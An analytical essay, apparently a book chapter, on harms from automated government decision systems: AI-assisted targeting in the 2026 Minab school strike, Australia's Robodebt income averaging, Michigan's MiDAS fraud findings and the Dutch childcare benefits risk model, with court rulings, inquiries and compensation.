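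Two widely repeated figures for how much labor the software saves predate the war with Iran. The claim that 20 people can do the work of 2,000 comes from Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published in August 2024. It compares the roughly 2,000 people who handled targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq with the 20 or so soldiers who managed a similar volume in exercises of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The other figure comes from a February 2024 Bloomberg article by Katrina Manson, in which one targeting officer estimated that he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it.

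Neither figure measures accuracy. A wrong file in an exercise kills nobody. The officer's estimate amounts to cutting the time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Manson also reported that soldiers in the corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time and Maven's algorithms about 60%. The corps wanted to go faster still, and Baker cites a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, which would leave each member of a 20-person team 72 seconds per decision.

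The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. The software merged radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture and suggested which unit should strike and with what, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review its output.

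### The strike on the Minab school

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths, counted at least 157 after identifying as many victims as it could by name. A senators' letter in July, released by Senator Schiff's office (2026), put the toll at 175 or more. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers, 182 in total, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The prosecutor's and Airwars' counts are probably closer, since they are later and more detailed.

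The school building had once been part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Sometime between 2013 and 2016, a fence was built to separate it from the base. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) also show three new public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target data to the military, still had the school wrongly coded as a military target when it passed the file to CENTCOM.

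One analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database, so the note never reached the people who chose targets. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter openly hostile to the administration, summarises Bloomberg's reporting on this. A letter from Senator Kaine's office, which demanded answers by August 14, 2026, cites public reports of the analyst's concerns and adds that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. Reviewers therefore checked the target more than once and failed to catch the error each time.

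Officials had another chance to catch the error. The New Arab reported that, according to three sources who spoke to CNN, the platform staff use to develop targets contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, which senior officials ignored for "expediency". Bloomberg's sources said some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent files, which it did not do for Minab. The two accounts are somewhat hard to reconcile. Perhaps the warnings concerned the age of the files in general, and staff hoped Maven would pick out the ones that mattered.

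Nobody whose job was to prevent civilian harm reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's staff for this work by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Congress had created a special office for the task and that Hegseth scaled it back soon after he took over. In a letter quoted by ScheerPost (2026), lawmakers argued that the department no longer had the people to do what the law requires.

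### Human error or the pace of the war

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blame human analysts for missing changes in the images and failing to add public information about the school to the database. They said the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and this was a fixed site that would already have been on the list. Just Security, a legal journal, also traces the error to the outdated coding and notes that officials thought an AI system was unlikely to have caused it. However, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg finding that Maven recommended the site. Both accounts could be true, because a system that works from an outdated list will recommend sites that are no longer valid targets.

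Baker thinks the pace removed the checks. The school appeared on Google Maps and in Iranian business listings, but he argues that nobody was going to check at a rate of a thousand decisions an hour. His best evidence comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when British officers led some of the shifts that approved urgent strikes. They worked more slowly and under tighter rules than their American colleagues, and their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. This supports him only in part, since the tighter rules may have prevented more harm than the slower pace did.

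He also overstates the speed. A thousand decisions an hour was a goal for an exercise, whereas 1,000 strikes in 24 hours is about 42 an hour. And haste can't explain why the military failed to correct the file in the nearly seven years after the analyst's note.

But an old error explains only why the school was on the list. In the last days of February, officials still had a procedure for catching such errors, and if CNN's sources are right, they skipped it to save time. This is a fairly pure case of crowding out, because the check stayed in the rules and staff bypassed it. Time was short because of an order for an extensive assault, which Maven made easier to carry out by condensing hours of work on each target list into minutes. The 2,000 people who did the work in 2003 were expensive, and most of them would never have opened the file on Minab, but a larger staff would have had more time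 for each file.

Cost does not explain the cuts to the civilian-harm teams, since nine salaries at CENTCOM are trivial beside a software contract worth more than $1 billion. Hegseth made his reasons fairly clear shortly after the war began, when he criticised "stupid rules of engagement" and complained that they get in the way of winning. A government with that attitude would probably have cut the same staff without Maven, though it might have struck fewer targets on the first day.

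Software could also have reduced the work of checking targets. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data, but after the strike it added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. CENTCOM has tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such tools were missing before the war because militaries rarely ask for them.

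### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon had not released its investigation by November 26, 2026, almost nine months after the strike. A general from outside CENTCOM submitted a first version in April, and CENTCOM then held on to it, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT. Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026) reported that senators drafted a provision in June to withhold three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over details. In October Bloomberg learned that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to release the report until after the midterm elections on November 3, and that the report blamed flawed intelligence, old images and overreliance on AI. Most of what is known about the decisions inside CENTCOM still comes from anonymous officials.

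Human Rights Watch (2026) rejected the idea of "a blameless mistake" because the military had clearly not taken all feasible precautions. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and the State Department dismissed the mission's report as not credible.

Nobody can yet say how many similar mistakes there were. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, told senators that 13,629 munitions had led to one active investigation of civilian casualties. That ratio, less than 0.01%, is a poor measure of the error rate because it mostly reflects how few cases CENTCOM has opened. An official who spoke to The Intercept (2026) expected hundreds of cases from Iran, and said the one person left on CENTCOM's civilian-harm team had still not finished those from Yemen.

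## Robodebt: automated welfare debts in Australia

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to claim at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 current and former welfare recipients. (All amounts in this section are in Australian dollars.) The government collected about $751 million from about 381,000 of them, and later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for the debts. Justice Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration".

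These recipients had a legal right to a procedure, unlike people on a military target list. Officials had to work out what each person had really earned, and anyone who disagreed could appeal to a tribunal. The Department of Human Services paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, and the Department of Social Services handled policy and legislation. A public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former judge, later examined both departments. Its overview of the scheme, which appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), is a good short account of how the procedure broke down.

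### From a lead to a debt

Australian welfare agencies have matched their records against other agencies' data for more than 30 years. Human Services sends recipients' identity details to the tax office, which looks for the same people in its own files. Software then compares the wages employers reported with the income recipients declared, as Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* explains.

Before 2015, a discrepancy was only a reason to investigate. Officers chose about 20,000 files a year, starting with those most likely to involve a large overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the difference, the officer required the employer to provide detailed pay records before the department decided whether to raise a debt.

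Staffing limited how many people the department could review. According to an email quoted in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the tax data for 2013–14 had flagged 260,000 people, but the department could review only about 30,000 that year. It also had 866,857 unexamined matches for the previous three years. Officers' limited time had protected those people from review, whether or not they had been honest, much as the effort of searching paper files protected the people in Surden's court records.

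Robodebt was a plan to review 866,857 welfare files. The cabinet proposal forecast gross savings of $1.1 billion, or about $1,270 per review. From September 2016, Human Services sent out 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files it used to review in a year.

| | Before 2015 | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 20,000 reviews a year | 20,000 notices a week after the full launch |
| Evidence for a debt | Pay records from the employer | Tax data, unless the recipient supplied something better |
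| Who collected the evidence | A compliance officer | The recipient |
| Period covered | One year at a time | Several years, going back about five |
| Income averaging | A last resort, often with the recipient's agreement | The automatic result if the recipient did not explain the discrepancy |

The forecast had a basic flaw because officers had already reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies in each of those years and had probably found most of the money. The Royal Commission also pointed out that a discrepancy does not prove an overpayment.

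### What averaging does to an irregular income

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they earned in each fortnight. The tax office usually had only a total for the year, or for the period the employer had entered. Robodebt divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period and compared the result with the income the recipient had declared.

Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the next 13. In this illustration, a recipient can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit (the free area), and each further dollar of income reduces the benefit by 50 cents (the taper).

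| Per fortnight | While working | While unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | 2,000 | 0 |
| Averaged earnings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit received | 0 | 500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | 50 |
| Alleged overpayment | 0 | 450 |

The year's wages of 26,000 average 1,000 a fortnight. That is 900 above the free area, so the taper cuts the benefit by 450, to 50. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of 450 in each of 13 fortnights, or 5,850 in all, although the person declared everything correctly and owes nothing. Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the demand to 6,435.

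The error arises because averaging moves wages from fortnights in which the person claimed nothing into fortnights in which each extra dollar reduces the benefit. Averaging does not harm someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Students were badly exposed because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* notes. A student who finishes a course in December and starts a full-time job in January fits the example almost exactly.

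Averaging can also understate real debts. If someone on benefits all year earned 600 in each of five fortnights and declared none of it, the true overpayment at the same rates would be 1,250. Averaging would spread the 3,000 over 26 fortnights, so nearly all of it would fall within the free area and the calculated debt would be only 200.

Human Services had tested the method before cabinet saw the proposal. An internal paper from December 2014 recorded that averaging increased debts by about 13%. That overall figure understates the errors in individual debts because overcharges and undercharges partly offset each other in the total, and an undercharge to one person does not help another who is wrongly charged $5,850.

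### Recipients had to disprove the debt

Before Robodebt, an officer had to establish that a debt existed. Under Robodebt, the department gave people a gross income figure and raised a debt unless they could contradict it. Some had to account for earnings from five years earlier, though the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help, and some people were embarrassed to tell a former boss they had been on welfare.

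Human Services still had the legal power to demand those records from employers itself. According to submissions that Victoria Legal Aid published from one of the later test cases, the government had not used this power or evaluated the income the applicant had reported at the time.

The design also discouraged contact. Officials deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online, and told officers to send callers back to the website. Many former recipients had moved or no longer checked their online accounts. Only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots got in touch, so the department had good reason to expect that it would decide most cases by averaging. By January 27, 2017, it had decided 76% of the cases in the online system this way, affecting 99,404 people.

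Replying did not always help. The first letter asked people to confirm the annual figure, and many did so because it was correct, but the letter did not warn them that the system would then average it. The debt notices did not explain the calculation either, and some people first heard of their debt from a collector. Measured against the hearing in *Goldberg*, Robodebt gave people a form of notice, which some never received, and a chance to answer, but it did not give them the reasons they needed to answer.

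### Warnings inside the government

Social Services learned of the proposal in October 2014. One of its officials later testified that it was so bad he wanted to swear, but neither he nor his colleagues told Human Services this. On November 7, a policy adviser wrote in an email that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that he could not see how anyone would defend the resulting debts in a tribunal or court. Social Services then asked its lawyers, who replied six weeks after the adviser's email with a single sentence saying that such a debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Nobody sent the lawyers' reply to Human Services before Christmas.

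Some managers at Human Services seem to have thought that averaging was lawful. A minute from June 2014 asserted that the Social Security Act allowed it and that only departmental policy restricted it. In January 2015 they asked their own lawyers three questions about online notices and automatic outcomes, but did not ask whether averaging was lawful. According to SBS, Holmes said that Human Services had asked about data matching without getting legal advice, while Social Services had the advice and did not pass it on.

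The substance of the objection reached Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister. In February 2015 he approved further work on the proposal, signing a document that reported advice that the scheme would need new legislation. The cabinet submission a few weeks later said that no new legislation was needed, and it did not mention averaging. The Royal Commission found it not credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the plan had changed so much in the meantime.

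By January 2017 newspapers were reporting on many people with demonstrably wrong debts, and one story concerned a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had written to the government explaining why averaging produced false debts. Ministers responded by attacking the critics and insisting that nothing had changed.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. Social Services gave him a new legal opinion that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. When he asked for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 opinion but falsely told him that Human Services had since changed the scheme to deal with the problem. In April 2017 he reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and he did not question whether averaging was legal. Ministers cited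 his report against critics for the next two years, so the inquiry probably prolonged the scheme. He raised the legality of averaging again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded him to leave it out of his 2019 report.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal was formally a stronger check because it could overturn welfare decisions. By the end of May 2017, its members had rejected income averaging in about 29 cases. Human Services had a duty to take account of those rulings, and it could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal if it thought they were wrong. Instead, it corrected the debts of the people who had won and kept averaging everybody else's income. The tribunal did not publish its lower-level decisions, so other recipients and their advisers could not easily learn of them. Only people confident enough to appeal a debt they could not understand reached the tribunal, and each successful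 appeal ended only one debt, while the department was sending thousands of notices a week.

In 2018 a tribunal ruling finally prompted Social Services to consult an outside law firm, Clayton Utz. In August the firm advised in a draft that the law did not permit the practice. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it, and the scheme ran for another 15 months.

### Two test cases end the scheme

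In 2019 two recipients asked the Federal Court to review their debts. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not prove a debt for someone with uneven earnings. Human Services recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case, rather than defend its method and obtain a ruling. The same tactic delayed rulings on other automated schemes. But the department's lawyers also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence of a steady income.

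On November 19, 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from tax data. The same day, the law firm Gordon Legal filed a class action. Eight days later, in the second case, *Amato*, the government consented to a declaration that the debt was invalid. In May 2020 it promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the rest.

The class action settled that November, on the first day of trial, for $112 million on top of the refunds. Murphy approved the settlement in 2021. After approved legal costs, it came to roughly $260 for each of about 394,000 people, mainly as interest on money the government had wrongly held.

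Another 202,000 members of the class got nothing, because the government had largely worked out their debts from payslips and bank statements. Those debts are the best evidence in the scheme's favour, since they suggest that many of the people it contacted had been overpaid. Some of the 433,000 people whose averaged debts were invalid may also have owed money, but the government had not established whether they did or how much, and its records are not enough to calculate an error rate now.

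### Inquiries and compensation

In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission, which a new government set up in August 2022, had access to far more documents. It reported in July 2023 that officials had used dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

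The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended attaching legal advice to cabinet proposals, publishing significant first-level tribunal decisions, and requiring departments to help the Ombudsman. It also proposed a legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review and public access to the algorithms. The government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle, according to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Its law on automated decisions is still pending.

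Holmes also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. The commission first declined to investigate. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a former High Court judge reconsidered the matter. The commission went on to investigate, hearing from the six and 33 other witnesses in private. In March 2026 it found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a Human Services manager, had intentionally misled Social Services officials during work on the 2015 cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who had run Human Services. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they made to investigators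 cannot be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

Evidence from the Royal Commission also led to further compensation. In September 2024, two recipients sought to overturn the 2021 settlement, arguing that their lawyers had agreed to it without knowing what officials knew. The Federal Court approved a new settlement on June 23, 2026. It adds $475 million in compensation, up to $60 million for administration and up to $13.5 million for legal costs. About 125,000 claimants had registered, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

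Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, people who had paid an averaged debt could choose a fixed sum, which the parties expected to be between $750 and $1,750. Those with larger losses could ask for an individual assessment, with up to $50,000 for personal injury. Bereaved relatives could also claim if a debt had contributed to a death and the loss had made them ill. The notice proposed paying $71.25 million of the compensation to the company that had funded the case, and in August the funder appealed over its payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

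Gordon Legal expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start paying individual assessments in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People with the most serious claims will wait until more than eight years after the scheme ended, partly because somebody now has to examine each case.

SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That figure appears to combine the cancelled debts with the two settlements. If so, about $1 billion of it is money the government demanded but never received. The scheme was meant to save money, but the settlements alone come to about $660 million.

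### Automation, the budget and the unlawful rule

Robodebt made debts cheaper to raise by no longer asking employers for pay records and by moving the rest of the process online. Only the second change depended on new software. Human Services had already made the first in 2015, when its staff ran a manual version that raised debts from tax data if recipients did not respond. The calculation only required dividing a year's income by 26. The online platform crashed, deleted some people's declared income and counted some earnings twice, and the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to handle enquiries. The scheme continued for three years anyway, which suggests that officials needed the rule that let them raise debts without pay records more than they needed the software.

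The Royal Commission stressed the pressure for savings. The government had come to power promising to reduce debt, and Morrison said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop". Yet compliance managers at Human Services had sketched the idea early in 2014, months before he took the job, to make their own work more efficient. When the two departments met to discuss budget measures that October, they talked about "the large number of matches we create with no capacity to complete". Cheap data matching had produced a backlog that looked like uncollected money, and the search for savings gave officials a reason to pursue it.

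The software and the averaging rule would each have done much less damage alone. If officers had applied averaging at the old pace of 20,000 files a year, they would have reached fewer than 90,000 people before November 2019, though they could have worked somewhat faster without having to contact employers. If the government had automated the letters but still required employers' records, it would have raised fewer debts, and the worker in the example would have owed nothing. Automation explains most of the scale, but so many of the debts were baseless because of the unlawful rule. To make the rule lawful, Parliament would have had to change people's past entitlements, which officials avoided by telling cabinet that no legislation was necessary.

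The old procedure was never repealed. Under the plan Human Services described in November 2014, officers would keep using it for the cases with the highest risk of overpayment and the automated method would handle the rest, which would mean less checking for the people with the least evidence against them.

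## Automated fraud accusations in Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was averaging people's wages nearly two years before Australia's Robodebt scheme did, and it went further by accusing them of fraud. The Dutch tax authority also treated tens of thousands of parents who claimed childcare benefits as fraudsters, but its software only selected applications for officials to check.

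Fraud is harder to establish than an overpayment because it requires intent. A mismatch between two databases may show that somebody received too much money, but a person has to ask the recipient and weigh the answer to find out whether they lied, misread a form or had an employer who filed the wrong figures.

### From a data mismatch to a fraud finding

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began operating in October 2013 and made fraud findings without staff involvement until August 2015. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed logic trees, fixed sequences of if-then rules that the agency itself had written.

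A case began when a former employer disputed a claim, or when the MiDAS software compared someone's benefits with the wages employers had reported for the quarter. MiDAS spread those wages evenly over 13 weeks, so someone who collected benefits in January and started a job in March appeared to have hidden income in January. Judge Alice Batchelder explained this in her partial dissent in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), a decision of the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. Robodebt's averaging in Australia had the same flaw. Carney (2026) notes in *Australian Social Services Scandals* that the department's own data showed fewer than one in ten social security clients had a steady income.

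MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, which did not contain the word "fraud" or explain what the agency suspected. The first question asked whether the person had deliberately given false information, and the software ignored a "no". The second asked why they had believed they were entitled to benefits, but none of the eight answers it offered was that the person had met the requirements. According to Batchelder, the outcome depended on the second question alone.

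| Response | Outcome |
|---|---|
| "I needed the money", or someone else had filed or reported for the person | Fraud |
| One of four other explanations, such as reporting net pay instead of gross | Overpayment by mistake |
| "Other" | The case left the automated process |
| No reply by the deadline | Fraud |

People had ten days to answer a questionnaire, or 14 if they dealt with the agency on paper. The U.S. Department of Labor later established that most of the fraud findings came from missed deadlines. MiDAS searched as far back as six years, so many people had long since returned to work and had no reason to check an old benefits account. It mailed other questionnaires to whatever address was in the database. Thousands came back undelivered, and nobody followed up. Some recipients were partly responsible for missing the notices. Patti Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal case, had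 agreed to receive notices online and admitted to deleting the emails about them.

After a fraud finding, the software issued three notices, which Batchelder says went out in separate envelopes and did not refer to one another. They gave the person 30 days to appeal. If nobody appealed, MiDAS billed the person for the overpayment, a penalty usually four times as large, and interest of 1% a month. On Batchelder's figures, $400 in benefits from four years earlier became a debt of $3,232, made up of the original $400, a $1,600 penalty and $1,232 in interest. If the person did not pay, MiDAS arranged for the agency to receive their state and federal tax refunds, and the agency then took part of their wages.

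Kevin Grifka, an electrician, lost his job in February 2014 and collected benefits for a few months. Shortly before Christmas he received a letter accusing him of fraud and demanding nearly $13,000. He took his pay stubs and layoff notice to an agency office three times, and the staff told him to fill out more paperwork. The state took his tax refund of about $8,500 and returned it the following summer, after he found a lawyer. He argued in his lawsuit that anyone who looked at his file would have seen the mistake, Bridge Magazine reported.

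### How many findings were wrong

Michigan recorded 7,164 unemployment fraud cases in 2013, 23,385 in 2014 and 25,472 in 2015, according to University of Michigan figures that Bridge Magazine published. The highest annual total before MiDAS was 10,535, in 2012.

The state eventually reviewed every fraud finding from the MiDAS period that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results separately for cases the computer decided and cases it passed to an investigator.

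| Who decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

These cases, together with 4,955 that people had already appealed, involved 49,910 people. News reports often give an error rate of 93%, which comes from a first review of about 22,000 cases decided by computer alone, but Batchelder notes that people have since questioned that figure. The 85% figure is a better estimate because it covers nearly twice as many cases.

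That error rate, however, applies to the fraud accusations, not to the debts. The state says that in most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. Someone who was overpaid $1,000 through an honest mistake owed $1,000, while a fraud finding usually raised the bill to $5,000 before interest.

The investigators' record was also poor. Staff applied the same logic trees as the software, and these required a fraud finding whenever someone failed to reply. Partway through the review, averaged wages had played a part in 72% of the reversals among these cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The gap between 85% and 44% may suggest that people caught some of the errors, but it does not measure how much investigators helped, because the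 two groups of cases probably differed in other ways.

### Why the agency automated

Bridge Magazine describes MiDAS as a replacement for staff, because the agency had laid off about 400 people, a third of its workforce, a year earlier. Wyant (2012), in *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees*, put the saving at about $35 million a year and the remaining staff at about 800. The state attributed the layoffs to a loss of federal money for running the programme, which falls when unemployment does. Of those who left, 177 were temporary workers hired during the recession. *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (CNNMoney, 2012) reported that about half the states faced similar cuts. Michigan had signed its software contract in August 2011, so managers may have expected to need fewer people, but the loss of federal money is enough to explain the layoffs.

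Service was bad even before MiDAS. In August 2012 the agency answered fewer than 10% of more than a million phone calls. An auditor later found that it also failed to answer over 90% of calls to the number on the fraud notices. Automation sent tens of thousands more people to an agency that was already too understaffed to answer most calls.

Pressure to find fraud better explains the design. An auditor estimated in 2011 that mistakes and fraud had cost the state $260 million (Michigan Public, *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office*, 2011). The auditor also found that the agency had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024). CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company, advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because it seemed too harsh on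 claimants. Much like high costs, that reluctance had protected people although no law required it, and automating the decisions removed it.

CSG also suggested the income averaging, as a fallback when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures. But it proposed that an examiner review each decision the software suggested, and that the questionnaire make clear that a reply was required. The agency did neither for the cases it fully automated. Reviewing every case would have taken staff time, so low cost was probably a reason to drop that safeguard, rather than a reason to start looking for fraud.

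The penalties gave the agency another incentive. Michigan's were the highest in the country, and Batchelder writes that the agency's operating fund grew by $152 million while it was using MiDAS. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had once run the agency, testified that he advised against using the logic trees for fraud and that nobody acted on his advice. According to a later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, turned off the automated findings in August 2015 after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, the Labor Department told her that federal rules did not allow automated fraud findings. Michigan has since outlawed fraud findings based only on discrepancies a computer has identified.

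### Cahoo and Bauserman

Cahoo and other claimants sued agency officials and contractors in federal court. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit allowed their due process claim to proceed but dismissed their Fourth Amendment and equal protection claims. The officials had asked for qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. The court denied it, even though a computer had ended the benefits, because *Goldberg* and similar cases had long required a hearing before the government takes someone's benefits or property.

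At that stage the judges had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true. In 2023, after the evidence had been gathered, the same appeals court granted immunity to Moffett-Massey and Geskey, the last two officials in the case. The four remaining plaintiffs had all stopped receiving benefits before MiDAS accused them. The state took their refunds or wages, or refused them new benefits, months or years after sending notices that explained how to appeal. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton found no earlier case that clearly condemned such a procedure, and wrote that the result would have been the same if staff had done all the work by hand. He did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional. He agreed with Batchelder that MiDAS was hard to defend as policy.

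Batchelder would have let a jury decide. In her view, the harm occurred when the agency declared people guilty, so a later chance to appeal could not cure it. Her account of how MiDAS worked seems more realistic than the majority's, because a right to appeal within 30 days is little use to somebody who doesn't know about the accusation. But the majority's narrower point, that nobody had produced evidence linking these two officials to the delivery failures, is difficult to answer.

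The district court had also refused to let the case proceed as a class action, partly because judges would have to find out whether each person had received notice. People the agency had accused in bulk therefore had to prove their cases individually in federal court.

The class action in the state courts went better. Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested on time. The agency took his tax refund the following June, before it had dealt with his protest. It then looked at his documents, concluded that he had been entitled to every payment, and returned the money.

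The agency argued that the law gave Bauserman no right to damages, but four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices disagreed in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). They held that people can sue the state for money when it violates the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or that branch already provides an adequate remedy. The dissenters objected mainly that only legislators may create such a right to sue. Like the Sixth Circuit in 2019, the majority considered only allegations and did not rule on whether MiDAS had violated due process. But its decision gave the claimants a way to claim damages, which the families of the Americans killed by drones never obtained.

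Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. An earlier ruling had limited the class to people who first lost money on or after March 9, 2015, 17 months after MiDAS began running. About 3,200 people qualified, according to Bridge Michigan (2024), for an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer said all of them would recover more than they had lost. Most of the other people MiDAS wrongly accused got at best a refund, from a separate $20.8 million that the agency set aside after its review.

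### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working Dutch parents can claim a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance, based on estimates, and settles the amount after the year ends. Parents must pay part of the cost themselves and keep records to prove it.

In 2013, the year MiDAS opened, the Dutch tax authority began to use a "risk-classification model". The model learned from past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and scored each new one on how likely it was to contain errors. Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that these officials did not know why an application had scored highly, so they began with a suspicion but did not know what in particular to ask about.

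One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, although foreigners who live in the country lawfully can also qualify for the benefit. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory, since citizenship has no bearing on whether someone reports their childcare hours correctly. The tax authority had removed the indicator in 2018, but its staff had also searched for applicants by nationality when they suspected organised fraud.

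In Michigan, the software made the finding, set the penalty and started collection. In the Netherlands, the software only produced a score, and officials decided what to reclaim. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs, the tax authority reclaimed the entire benefit for the year, so small errors led to ruinous debts.

In an example with invented numbers, a family's childcare costs €12,000, of which the benefit covers €10,000 and the parents owe €2,000. The parents have proof of paying only €1,800 of their share. A proportional rule would recognise costs of €11,800 and reduce the benefit by the same fraction, so the family would repay about €167. The all-or-nothing rule required them to repay the full €10,000, about 60 times as much. Over several years and with more than one child, debts reached tens of thousands of euros. Officials also classed many parents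 as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused them a payment plan for that reason.

Parents could appeal, and many did, but for years the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, held that the statute required full repayment. In October 2019 it reversed its position and allowed proportional recovery under the same statute. The court later acknowledged that it had followed the strict reading for too long. Parents could therefore get a hearing before an independent judge throughout, but it gave them little protection while the judges deferred to the tax authority's reading of the law.

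Officials also selected some of the victims without the model. Harsh recoveries began before 2013, and investigators often went after every family that used a particular childminding agency. In 2017 the National Ombudsman, who handles complaints against the government, criticised one such operation, in which officials who suspected an agency had stopped the benefits of more than 200 families that used it. Politicians had demanded a crackdown after a 2013 scandal over Bulgarians who registered in the country briefly to collect benefits. Without any software, officials would have had the same rule, the same courts and much the same political pressure. The model reduced the work of choosing whom to check and probably made the choice more discriminatory, but it does not explain the size of the debts.

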